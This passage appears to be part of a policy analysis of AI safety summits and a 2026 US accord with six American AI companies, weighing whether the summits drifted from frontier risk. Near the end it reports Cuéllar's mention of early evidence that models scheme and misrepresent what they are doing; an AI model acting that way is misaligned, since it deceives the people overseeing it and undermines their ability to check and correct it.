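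The accord is strong evidence that governments have not lost interest in safety. The administration that was most hostile to the language of the early summits obtained promises with firmer dates than any in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Outside auditors could also make up for one of the main weaknesses of the Seoul commitments, which left nearly every judgement to the company.

However, US officials may have become more worried as the models improved, so an agreement in September 2026 does not show what they thought in February, when the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The survival of the American institute is better evidence that they had some interest in frontier safety throughout.

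The accord is also much narrower than a summit agreement. All six companies are American, whereas the sixteen at Seoul included French, South Korean, Emirati and Chinese developers. The companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not help a government in Nairobi or Brasília that wants a say in how much risk American companies may take. Washington had lost interest in settling these matters with other governments, or never had any under Trump.

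### Whether "drift" is the right word

Some of the people closest to the summits dispute that anything went wrong. Cuéllar says that New Delhi's attention to crop yields and public services was a necessary part of building a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join, not a dilution of it. He argues that people who expect to gain nothing from a technology have little reason to take part in discussing how to govern it.

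He compares AI with fossil fuels. They brought cheap fertiliser, transport and medicines, but people who were already well off might have noticed mainly the pollution, or at best a business opportunity. Similarly, an AI system that is worse than a good doctor may look like a risk in Denmark and an improvement in a district with no doctors. A summit that discusses only the risk in effect adopts the perspective of people who already have good doctors.

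DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) adds that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. On this view, New Delhi delivered practical projects, as the others had, and critics are holding it to a standard that Bletchley would also have failed. Singh and colleagues go further and regard diffusion as a legitimate basis for cooperation in its own right, even before governments have dealt with safety.

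These are good arguments for adding benefits to the agenda, but weaker ones for what the hosts removed from it. Cuéllar himself thinks governments still do not take loss of control seriously enough, and mentions early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing. He also concedes that nobody can yet be confident that every dangerous frontier model will be tested before release. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried before the New Delhi summit that such a broad agenda would dilute "what was started at Bletchley" (Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*).

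"Drift" describes the series of summits better than it describes any single one. The French and the Indians chose their agendas deliberately and said so, but no government or committee decided that the summits as a whole should stop dealing with frontier risk, and none was responsible for asking whether they should. Cuéllar's hope that a wider group will eventually accept a safety agenda is reasonable, but no host has yet proposed one to the governments that joined in New Delhi.
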